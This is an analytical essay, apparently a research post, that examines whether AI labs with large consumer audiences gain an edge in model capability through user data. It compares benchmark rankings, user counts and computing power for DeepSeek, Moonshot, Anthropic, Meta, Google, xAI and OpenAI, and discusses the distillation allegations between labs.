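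DeepSeek still fell on the ECI, from second in January 2025 to fourth by the middle of the year and seventh by September 2026. An updated R1 in May 2025 scored only 2.4 points higher than the original, and OpenAI's o3 was already 5 points above the update. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0. The gap had grown from under 2 points to more than 9, and this time the 90% intervals were far apart.

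DeepSeek's next big release was V4 Pro in April 2026, an open weights model, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, ten points above V3.2 (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models*, 2026). But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at 60 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 54 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In September, an updated V4 Pro scored 36 on the harder version of the index, 17 points behind the leaders and also behind the best models from Z.AI, Moonshot and Alibaba (Artificial Analysis).

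DeepSeek might have fallen further without its users. The computing power it used for training also grew very little. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, only a quarter more than V3. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 16 times the V3.2 figure. Because DeepSeek's weights were open, many people also used its models through other companies, which kept the records of that use. These factors make it hard to isolate the effect of the surge in users, but the surge does count against a *strong* loop, in which an audience of that size is enough to keep a lab near the front.

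### Doubao, Kimi and Z.AI

Comparing labs within China removes some of the differences between them, since they compete in the same home market and much of their user data is in the same language. ByteDance's Doubao is the largest assistant there. It had 26 million monthly users in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and 157 million in August 2025 (Chow, *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*). By May 2026 it had 382 million, against 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek (QuestMobile figures, in TechNode, 2026). These counts are rough, as AppInChina (2026) gave Doubao only 213 million in March 2026.

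| Lab | Monthly users | Artificial Analysis index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 382m (May 2026) | no score in the published top group |
| Alibaba | 167m (May 2026) | 40 |
| DeepSeek | 130m (May 2026) | 36 |
| Moonshot | about 9m (end of 2025) | 44 |
| Z.AI | no published count | 44 |

Among the four labs with scores, the two without a mass consumer audience scored higher than the other two. Four labs are too few for a correlation to mean much, but this is the opposite of what the feedback loop would produce.

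ByteDance's models are harder to rank because evaluators outside China have tested them less often. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) included ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 in a chart with DeepSeek's R1 and noted that some of the scores were estimates based partly on company claims. In July 2026, six labs had a model above 50 on the index, and ByteDance was not among them (Artificial Analysis). This is weak evidence that ByteDance lacked a strong model, since it may have had one that nobody had tested independently. Still, there is no public sign that Doubao's audience helped ByteDance overtake its smaller rivals.

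The kind of use may matter here. TechNode reported that users of China's AI apps averaged 92.7 visits and 183 minutes a month, or about two minutes per visit. That is long enough to get a recipe or a translation, but it rarely produces a record of someone working through a hard problem.

Moonshot's Kimi is the best test because its audience shrank. In early 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, put Kimi's monthly users above 36 million, according to TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze*. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the figure lower, at more than 20 million, and estimates that Kimi then lost over half its audience while DeepSeek was growing, finishing 2025 with about 9 million. Moonshot had stopped advertising in February.

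Moonshot's models improved during the months when Kimi's consumer use fell. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked second to GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis's tests of tool use and independent work, and it replaced DeepSeek's V3.2 as the best open model for coding (Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally*). Moonshot was then around sixth among labs on the ECI, and by September 2026 it was third.

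That climb was less dramatic than it looks. K2 Thinking was about 5.3 points behind the best released model when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the leader in the September 2026 data. Moonshot kept pace with the frontier, unlike several other labs. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also cautioned, hours after K3's launch, that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work.

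By the time it released K3, Moonshot also had more paying users. According to Sacra, its early base consisted of coders and solo entrepreneurs, and its annualised revenue reached $300 million in June 2026. After Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, its paying users quadrupled, and the company told investors that overseas revenue overtook domestic revenue within days (KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*). Nobody can train a new model in a few days, so the better model brought in the customers. But records of how those customers used it could have helped Moonshot train K3 six months later, so K2 Thinking is clearer evidence than K3 that a lab can rise without a growing consumer audience.

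Z.AI has published no comparable user count, so its record is less complete. Without an app in QuestMobile's top tier, it raised its ECI score from 144.6 in December 2025 to 149.9 in April 2026 (Epoch AI) and narrowed its gap with the leader from 9.6 points to 7.8.

### Anthropic's consumers and its chat policy

Claude was a minor consumer product for most of its history. In January 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek launched its app, DeepSeek's website had more traffic than Claude's, though only about a nineteenth of ChatGPT's. Later that month, average daily use of DeepSeek's app rose by more than 700% in a week, while Claude's rose by 6% (Sensor Tower). In August 2025, Claude's phone app still had only about 9 million monthly users.

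Anthropic ranked much closer to the top in model capability than in number of users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has an ECI of 130.0, slightly above the 129.8 of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released that November. The table shows Anthropic's progress from early 2025, using one edition of Epoch AI's data so that the scores are comparable.

| Date | Anthropic's model | ECI | A leading rival | ECI |
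|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0 | o3-mini | 141.6 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.7 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model.

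The early part of this record is especially useful because, until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' conversations by default. It could use chats submitted as feedback, such as with a thumbs-up, and material people had explicitly volunteered. It could also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its safety systems. OpenAI, by contrast, could train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out. So when Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet matched strong OpenAI models, Anthropic had a much smaller consumer audience and used little of what that audience wrote.

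On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced new consumer terms that let people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether it could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Existing users eventually had until 8 October to decide, and the sharing switch in the notice was on by default. For those who agreed, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Business plans and API access stayed under separate terms, which barred training on customers' material without their agreement.

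Anthropic closed the gap fastest after this change, going from 5.3 points behind GPT-5 in August 2025 to 0.6 behind the best rival in February 2026. Opus 4.5 could have been trained on at most about three months of the newly available conversations, and Opus 4.6 on at most about five. This timing fits the view that user data improves models, but Anthropic's revenue and computing power were also growing, and the company hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without these conversations.

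Anthropic's consumer audience grew later still. Most of the growth in Claude's phone app between August 2025 and August 2026 seems to have followed Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which brought Anthropic close to the top. Claude was already the third-largest assistant in Sensor Tower's May 2026 estimates, a month before Fable 5, so some of the growth came before Anthropic had a clear lead. Better models probably attracted many of these users, but any data they supplied came too late to explain how Anthropic first got near the frontier.

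### Business customers and programmers

A lab with few consumer users can still have many professional ones. When Anthropic announced a funding round in September 2025, it reported more than 300,000 business customers and annualised revenue above $500 million from Claude Code. Phone-app user counts exclude those customers, although their work can produce far more data per person than casual chat.

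Useful coding data doesn't require many people. Suppose 100,000 programmers, far fewer users than a leading consumer app has, each run five sessions a day with a coding agent. If only one session in a thousand yields a problem that is hard enough, has working tests and can legally be used for training, the developer would get 500 problems a day. After 16 days it would have 8,000, as many as the GitHub bug repairs in R1's training data.

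This is the best reason to doubt that Anthropic succeeded without user data, but contracts limit which data it can use. Anthropic can train on a Claude Code session from a personal plan if the programmer has left sharing on, but it can't train on a session under a standard business contract unless the customer agrees. Many of the most demanding tasks are probably done under business contracts. Researchers can still learn from business customers' complaints and then write or buy similar problems.

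Claude was also good at coding before Claude Code existed. In DeepSeek's tests, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o solved 38.8% (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*). R1 and o1, both newer reasoning models, reached about 49%. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025. Programmers already used Claude through other companies' tools, but Anthropic had no mass-market coding agent of its own, and its terms kept most of those programmers' work out of training. The feedback loop that MBI Deep Dives describes may have extended Anthropic's lead in coding, but can't have started it.

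Guo and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's weakness in software repair to limited reinforcement learning on this kind of task. They had done little of it because checking an attempted repair takes a long time, which slows training. They expected to fix the weakness with better engineering and more training, and did not mention a shortage of programmers among DeepSeek's users.

### Learning from rivals' outputs

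Small labs might still depend indirectly on data from other companies' users. A developer can train its model on answers from a stronger one, a technique called distillation. If OpenAI improved ChatGPT by learning from hundreds of millions of people, a lab that trains on ChatGPT's answers gets some of that improvement too. In that case, DeepSeek and Moonshot would show only that a lab can do without its own users.

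Some copying is unintentional. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek built V3's pre-training data from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them. Any lab that collected web pages after ChatGPT's launch has probably collected such answers too.

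Rivals have also accused the Chinese labs of copying on purpose. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check the attribution because Anthropic identified the accounts itself.

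If the numbers are right, they are large enough to matter. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1, and Moonshot allegedly collected more than four times that many from Claude. DeepSeek allegedly collected far fewer, but Anthropic also alleged that it had used Claude to grade answers, which can improve a model without giving it any answers to copy.

Copying explains R1's reasoning less well. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply collect the full text. R1-Zero's gains on AIME came from millions of its own attempts and an automatic check of the results. V3, the model it started from, may have learned from other models' worked solutions on the web, which would have improved R1-Zero's first attempts. But its later improvement didn't require a rival's answers.

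The rankings fit copying fairly well. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. A lab that learns mostly from its rivals would trail them like this, but so would one that has fewer chips or waits for others to show which methods work. At its release, however, Kimi K3 had the highest score of any model on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Copying alone probably wouldn't produce that result, but copying several rivals and then training further could.

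Distillation also transfers the stronger model's abilities, and users may have contributed little to those. Anthropic trained the Claude models of early 2025 on few of its consumers' conversations, so a lab that copied Claude then was benefiting mostly from Anthropic's researchers, computing power and hired experts. The copying counts as borrowing user data only if user data made the copied model better, which is the point in dispute.

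The objection is strong for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their histories show that a lab can get within months of the frontier without a large audience of its own, but not that it could do so if no other lab had deployed a model widely. The objection applies much less to Anthropic, because a lab at the frontier has no clearly better model to copy. If a lab can get much of what a rival learned from its users by buying a few million exchanges with the rival's model, those users give the rival only a brief advantage.

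## Labs with vast reach and uneven rank: Meta, Google and xAI

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic neared the frontier without a mass consumer audience, but such an audience could still help the companies that have one. Meta, Google and xAI can each show an AI product to hundreds of millions or even billions of people through apps and websites those people already use. Since the start of 2025, each lab's models have been close to the top at some times and well behind at others. Reach changes slowly, so if it did much for model quality, these three labs should have ranked high and stayed there.

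### Meta's billion users and Llama 4

Meta introduced its assistant, Meta AI, in September 2023. In April 2024 it put the assistant into the search boxes of WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, where people could use it without downloading anything. Zuckerberg reported more than 500 million monthly users that autumn and a billion the following May.

Llama 4, the family of models behind the assistant, came out in April 2025 and was a disappointment. Its best released model was soon 14.5 points behind OpenAI's on the ECI. For a few days Llama 4 looked much stronger on LMArena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation and didn't release it. The Maverick that people could download ranked 32nd. Meta could evidently build a model whose answers casual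 users liked, and having a billion casual users should help most with that, but it didn't bring Meta close to the leaders in maths, science or programming.

Zuckerberg then rebuilt the organisation. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new effort, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. The new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, opened in the summer of 2025. Scale AI's main business was paying people to write and grade training examples. This was an odd investment for a company whose users supply plenty of good examples for free, although Meta may mostly have wanted Wang.

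The division's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis index. Its successor scored 51 three months later. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the gains were largest in scientific reasoning, coding and knowledge. The coding score rose from 59 to 71. The knowledge score rose because the model guessed less often, even though the share of factual questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 45% to 41%. Instagram conversations probably contributed little to the improvement in coding.

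Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third among all models on 2 September, behind two Claude models, while only Meta's partners could use its strongest setting (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October, Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and OpenAI's best model scored 53 (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). Meta ranked second among all labs for about two weeks.

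It lost that place on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to harder tests. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's best model came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored at most 50, and Meta was fourth among labs at best. In November the standard version of Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), while OpenAI's newest model scored 62.

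Meta's recovery is also less striking on the ECI. In early September 2026, before Epoch AI had scored Muse Spark 1.3, Meta was still eighth, although its gap to OpenAI had narrowed from 14.5 points to 6.5, or a little under six months at the usual pace of frontier progress.

### What changed at Meta

Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, up only 3% in a year, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Meta AI already had a billion users when Llama 4 was trailing rival models. Daily use of the assistant rose by 60%, but only after Meta had rebuilt it around Muse Spark, a better model.

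Meta's staff, methods and computing power changed a great deal. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a fourteen-month overhaul in which the company rebuilt its training software from scratch and scaled up pre-training and reinforcement learning. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power.

The same announcement describes an experiment on where the improvement came from. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort on two sets of tasks, one of kinds it had targeted in post-training and one of kinds it had not. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when they reasoned for longer. But when the two models scored the same on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones. Meta attributes the difference to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger pre-trained base model.

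If that is right, much of Meta's latest progress came from the stage of training where users' ratings and task records matter least. But the evidence is only one company's comparison of two models, and the larger model may have had better training data as well as more computing power.

Meta also changed how it releases models. Anyone could download Llama and run it elsewhere, so other companies kept the records of that use. Muse Spark and Muse Wonder are proprietary, so Meta may get much better data than before from programmers who use them through its own service. This data may help future models, but it can't explain the first Muse Spark's capability, because Meta had no earlier Muse customers to learn from.

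The same is true of Muse, the agent that Meta launched in August 2026 to carry out tasks for people. Veiga reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. The agent can have contributed little to Muse Wonder, which came out nine days before that date.

A supporter of the feedback loop could argue that Meta had valuable data all along and the old team failed to exploit it. Nothing public rules this out. If so, the conversations of a billion people were of little use until Meta had also spent billions of dollars on researchers and chips. Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the October results, arrived two and a half years after Meta AI appeared in the search boxes.

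### Google's rank went up and down as Gemini grew

Billions of people were using Google's search engine when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, first in the United States and Britain, and renamed it Gemini the next year. Two decades of search records had not given Google a head start with chatbots, because knowing which web page someone clicked doesn't show what a good written answer would have been.

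Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'*, noted that analysts and technologists, including a former Google chief executive, had described the company as behind since ChatGPT's launch. By the time the article appeared, that description was out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led LMArena in mid-2025 with a rating of 1,470, according to Google, and Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Artificial Analysis index that November.

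Google's rank has changed often since then. In January 2026 its best model scored 48, behind OpenAI's at 50 and Anthropic's at 49 (The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*). It led in February and was level with both rivals in April, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). By Artificial Analysis's scores, it was third again on 7 June and seventh by September. It recovered at the end of that month (Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)) and returned to first place four weeks later (Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)), but held the lead for less than three weeks. On 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place behind Claude Fable 5.2, leaving Google third (Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)). Google released another model the next day and remained third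 (Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026)).

Gemini's user count rose during this period and never fell. Google reported the counts in the table, and each row shows the latest one available at the time.

| Date | Google's rank among labs, Artificial Analysis index | Gemini's monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1st | 650m |
| January 2026 | 3rd | 650m |
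| February 2026 | 1st | 750m |
| April 2026 | tied 1st | 750m |
| 7 June 2026 | 3rd | 900m |
| 4 September 2026 | 7th | over 1bn |
| 30 September 2026 | level with OpenAI, in the top three | over 1bn |
| 28 October 2026 | 1st | over 1bn |
| 18 November 2026 | 3rd | over 1bn |

Google fell from first place in November to seventh in September, even though its audience grew by more than half. User data could still have improved every one of these Gemini models, because a lab's rank also depends on its rivals. But other factors affected Google's rank more than the extra users did.

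One of them was the absence of Gemini 3.5 Pro, a large model that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said would arrive in June 2026. Google still hadn't released it in September, and the company's best entry was a model from Flash, its line of small, fast models. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had discarded candidates for the larger model because they improved too little on Flash.

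Shao's article also suggests that popularity can hold a lab back. Google told investors that outside developers were running about 22 billion tokens a minute through its models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and that computing power was in short supply. Chips used to serve customers can't be used for training at the same time, and a company with heavy demand has good reason to favour models that are cheap to run. Shao presents this as a commercial incentive to keep improving Flash, and doesn't claim that it caused the delay. But heavy demand works against the feedback loop here, since more use leaves less computing power for the next large model.

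Google recovered most sharply in agentic work. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether an agent can finish jobs by typing commands into a computer, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 4%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 57%. Google had struggled with long jobs that took many steps, but it had not always been weak at programming. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found Gemini 3 Pro ahead on two of the index's three coding tests.

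The improvement followed a decision by management. Shao reports that Google moved researchers and computing power into coding from the start of 2026, and that by April it had formed a special team with its co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. Some of the training material may have come from people using Gemini to write software. But Gemini already had more than 750 million users before the improvement, so a large user base was not enough to produce it.

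Most of those people were not using Google's best model. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, only selected organisations had access to it. Huxiu reported that Google was distilling Carbon into a smaller model to keep costs manageable for a billion users. A lab with a very large free audience has to do something like this, so the records it collects mostly show a small model's mistakes, many of which its largest model no longer makes.

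### xAI before Cursor

Elon Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot Grok in November 2023 inside X, formerly Twitter. Only paying subscribers could use it until xAI opened it to everyone on X at the end of 2024. X claimed about 600 million monthly users in 2025. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, reported 117 million monthly Grok users as of March. If both figures are roughly right, at most about one in five X users was using Grok, since some people use Grok outside X.

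X also gives xAI a constant supply of public posts, which are useful for answering questions about the news. Unlike interaction data, these posts don't show what people would ask a model to do or whether they would be satisfied with the result.

xAI rose quickly in the capability rankings in 2025, although its audience was much smaller than ChatGPT's or Gemini's and X's audience stayed about the same size. It ranked seventh on the ECI in January and fifth by the middle of the year, after releasing Grok 3 in February. Grok 4, released in July, immediately took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 73 points, three more than the best models from OpenAI and Google. xAI attributed the improvement to a large increase in reinforcement learning, run on a cluster of 200,000 chips, and a broader collection of problems with verifiable answers.

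By the spring of 2026 xAI's position depended on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the March ratings from Arena, the new name of LMArena. They work like ratings in chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

The last column of the table applies this formula to each lab's model and OpenAI's.

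| Lab | Arena rating | Chance that a voter prefers its answer to OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 53% |
| xAI | 1,495 | 52% |
| Google | 1,494 | 52% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | – |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 42% |

The top four labs were almost level.

xAI did worse on tests with harder tasks. On 7 June Grok 4.3 scored 53.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind the best models from six other labs. Some of the difference is a matter of dates, because Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models after March. Coding was a particular weakness. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* described xAI as behind both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, and as losing staff.

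In August, Grok 4.6 roughly matched OpenAI's best model, according to Axios. SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor by then, so this recovery doesn't clearly show what X's audience could do for a model. The earlier record is clearer evidence, because X's audience stayed large while xAI rose from seventh on one index to first on another within six months and was seventh again within another year.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

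Microsoft, Amazon and Apple also have at least as much reach as X, but none of them has had the leading general model. When Artificial Analysis published its new index in October 2026, the top models on its nine tests came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot.

Microsoft has long had users whose work produces the signal that the feedback loop needs. Its subsidiary GitHub introduced the coding assistant Copilot in 2021, more than three years before Anthropic released Claude Code, and programmers accept, edit or reject the code it suggests. Yet Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that GitHub's newest version, Copilot Fusion, divides its work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This suggests that an early supply of such records is not enough to produce the best coding model.

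Microsoft had good reasons for not turning Copilot's early lead into a frontier model of its own. It had invested heavily in OpenAI and could use OpenAI's models, and until late 2025 their contract restricted its freedom to build frontier models itself. Contracts with business customers also kept much of Copilot's use out of training. Copilot's history shows that a company can be first to a mass audience of programmers and still end up buying its models from others, but because of these constraints it doesn't show that coding data is worthless.

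Amazon has sold hundreds of millions of devices that run its voice assistant, Alexa. It develops its own models, but when it rebuilt Alexa in 2025 it also used Claude, made by Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor. Most spoken requests to Alexa are for music, timers and the weather, so years of them were probably of little use for training a model that has to reason.

Apple has more than two billion devices in use, but in January 2026 it agreed to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. Apple says it doesn't train its models on users' private data or on their interactions with its products. Its case therefore shows only that reach alone doesn't improve models, and is almost no evidence of how much user data helps.

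### Were these the wrong users?

Supporters of the feedback loop can reasonably reply that the users may have been too new to help or may have asked for things that were too easy, or that the labs may not have used the data.

Meta AI's short history plausibly explains part of Llama 4's weakness. Meta AI reached most of its audience after April 2024, and Llama 4 came out only a year later. Because labs take time to train on the records they collect, Llama 4 may have missed many of the best ones. But if this were the main problem, labs should rise in rank as they collect conversations for longer. Google had been collecting conversations with Bard and Gemini for more than three years by September 2026, and it ranked lower than it had in the middle of 2025.

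The argument about easy requests has better support. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, it said it had responded to feedback on the previous version by improving the model's style and structure, and that the answers were now more creative and better formatted. User feedback changed the model, but Google described the change as one of presentation. The Llama 4 episode on LMArena also suggests that a lab can please casual judges without a strong model.

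The labs with the largest audiences have not reliably led LMArena, where casual users vote on models. They should do best there if casual use mainly trains a model to please casual users. Google, with one of the largest audiences, led in mid-2025. In March 2026, however, Anthropic was first, xAI was second, and OpenAI, which had the most users, was fourth. Meta was not among the six labs in the top group.

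A very large user base should supply enough hard problems for training even if nearly everything its users ask is trivial. Suppose that each of Meta AI's billion monthly users has just one conversation a month, and that only one conversation in 10,000 contains a really hard problem. Meta would collect 100,000 hard problems a month, more than the roughly 80,000 that DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning on reasoning.

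Casual users seldom supply a way to check the answer. Someone who asks WhatsApp's assistant about a tax form usually leaves without saying whether the advice was right. The lab then has to find the rare hard questions among thousands of easy ones and pay an expert to answer them. It may be cheaper to pay the expert to write the questions too.

The best evidence that casual data is a poor substitute for professional data is what these companies have paid for. Meta and SpaceX each already had a far larger audience than Cursor, yet Meta has offered customers a discount in exchange for the right to train on their use of its models, and SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor. SpaceX was also buying customers, engineers and a popular product, so the price doesn't measure the value of the data, but both companies acted as if they needed more than their existing users provided.

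If this reply is right, the feedback loop may still operate, but only among programmers and other professionals whose work a computer can check. A lab's total number of users would then be the wrong thing to count, and Meta's advantage in distribution, which Zuckerberg expects to last, would help its models much less than he has suggested.

The claim that the labs left their data unused is the hardest to test. It is clearly true of Apple. WhatsApp encrypts messages between people, so Meta can't train on those either, but the encryption doesn't cover what people write to Meta AI. Meta and Google both allow themselves to train on at least some conversations with their assistants. Outsiders can't see how much of this data reached a particular model. They also can't distinguish a lab that never tried user data from one that tried it, found that it helped very little and dropped it.

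## Other explanations for rank: timing, compute and unreleased models

Audience size explains little about how Meta, Google and xAI moved in the rankings. OpenAI is a better case for the feedback loop, because it has had the largest chatbot audience for most of the time since the end of 2022 and has often had the best model too. But if user data produced its lead in models, OpenAI should have had the large audience before it had the lead.

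### GPT-4 came before ChatGPT's users

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, with a model from its GPT-3.5 series. GPT-4 had already finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI pre-trained it on public material, such as web pages, and on data licensed from other companies. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and, by Epoch AI's count, topped the ECI for 352 days, longer than any model since.

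User data could still have influenced the released version of GPT-4, because OpenAI kept refining the model until its release, and ChatGPT was public for the last three and a half months of that period. Human graders preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts that OpenAI took from ChatGPT and from developers who used its models. But OpenAI also found that GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its training on human feedback, and concluded that the model's ability in exams came mainly from pre-training.

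Pre-training was so regular that OpenAI could predict part of the result from computing power. It trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the model's error in predicting the next token, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. The constants depend partly on the training data, so better data might have helped. Still, OpenAI could plan a large improvement before it had a mass audience. It did have some earlier users, since it had sold developers access to its models since 2020.

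In 2023, OpenAI had both the most users and the best model, but ChatGPT's users could not have contributed to GPT-4's pre-training, which finished before ChatGPT launched. A good model can also attract users, as later happened with Claude and DeepSeek.

Timing mattered as well as quality. Google had a large model, PaLM, in April 2022, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 114.6, compared with 118.6 for GPT-3.5. The 90% intervals overlap widely, so the two may have been about equally capable. Google didn't release PaLM as a chatbot, while OpenAI released a free one to the public. Launching early therefore helped OpenAI considerably in gaining its first hundred million users.

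### Leads shrank while ChatGPT grew

ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to a billion in August 2026. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. Leads in capability stayed short, although OpenAI's should have grown longer if more users meant a bigger advantage. Epoch AI found that the 17 models to lead the ECI after GPT-4 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

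Faster progress explains part of the change. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A lead of 7 points lasts a year when the frontier rises by 7 points a year, but only six months when it rises by 14. The faster pace alone would have cut GPT-4's 352-day lead to about 180 days.

Counting leads by model also makes OpenAI's position look weaker than it was. When o1 replaced o1-mini at the top, one lead ended and another began, even though both models were OpenAI's. By the scores in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI had the top model for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and early June 2026. This is some of the best evidence for the feedback loop, since the lab with the largest chatbot audience was nearly always first.

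OpenAI's lead over its rivals had almost disappeared, though. GPT-4 was 6.6 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2 when Claude 2 came out in July 2023, although the early scores are rough. By February 2026, OpenAI led Anthropic by less than a point, which is far too little to separate two models, and Google ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index that month. Several well-funded rivals had entered the field, so user data may have helped OpenAI while the rivals' money and talent offset the benefit. But the shrinking lead is evidence against a user-data loop strong enough to keep a leader out of reach.

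### Does computing power predict rank better than users do?

OpenAI probably also had the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American labs at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The estimates cover computing power used for research, training and serving customers. The last column of the table shows the ECI of each lab's best model at the time.

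| Lab | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Best ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25m–2.19m | 154.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01m–2.55m | 153.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84m–1.72m | 149.6 |
| Meta | 1.00m | 0.61m–1.64m | 133.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 0.55m–0.70m | 147.1 |

In all three comparisons below, ranking developers by computing power matches their capability ranking at least as well as ranking them by number of users does. The figures for users are ranges because it is unclear whether Google or Meta had more users and, at the end of 2025, whether Claude or Grok did.

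| Capability ranking of the five labs | Rank correlation with computing power | Rank correlation with users |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, end of 2025 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| ECI, early September 2026 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index, 4 September 2026 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

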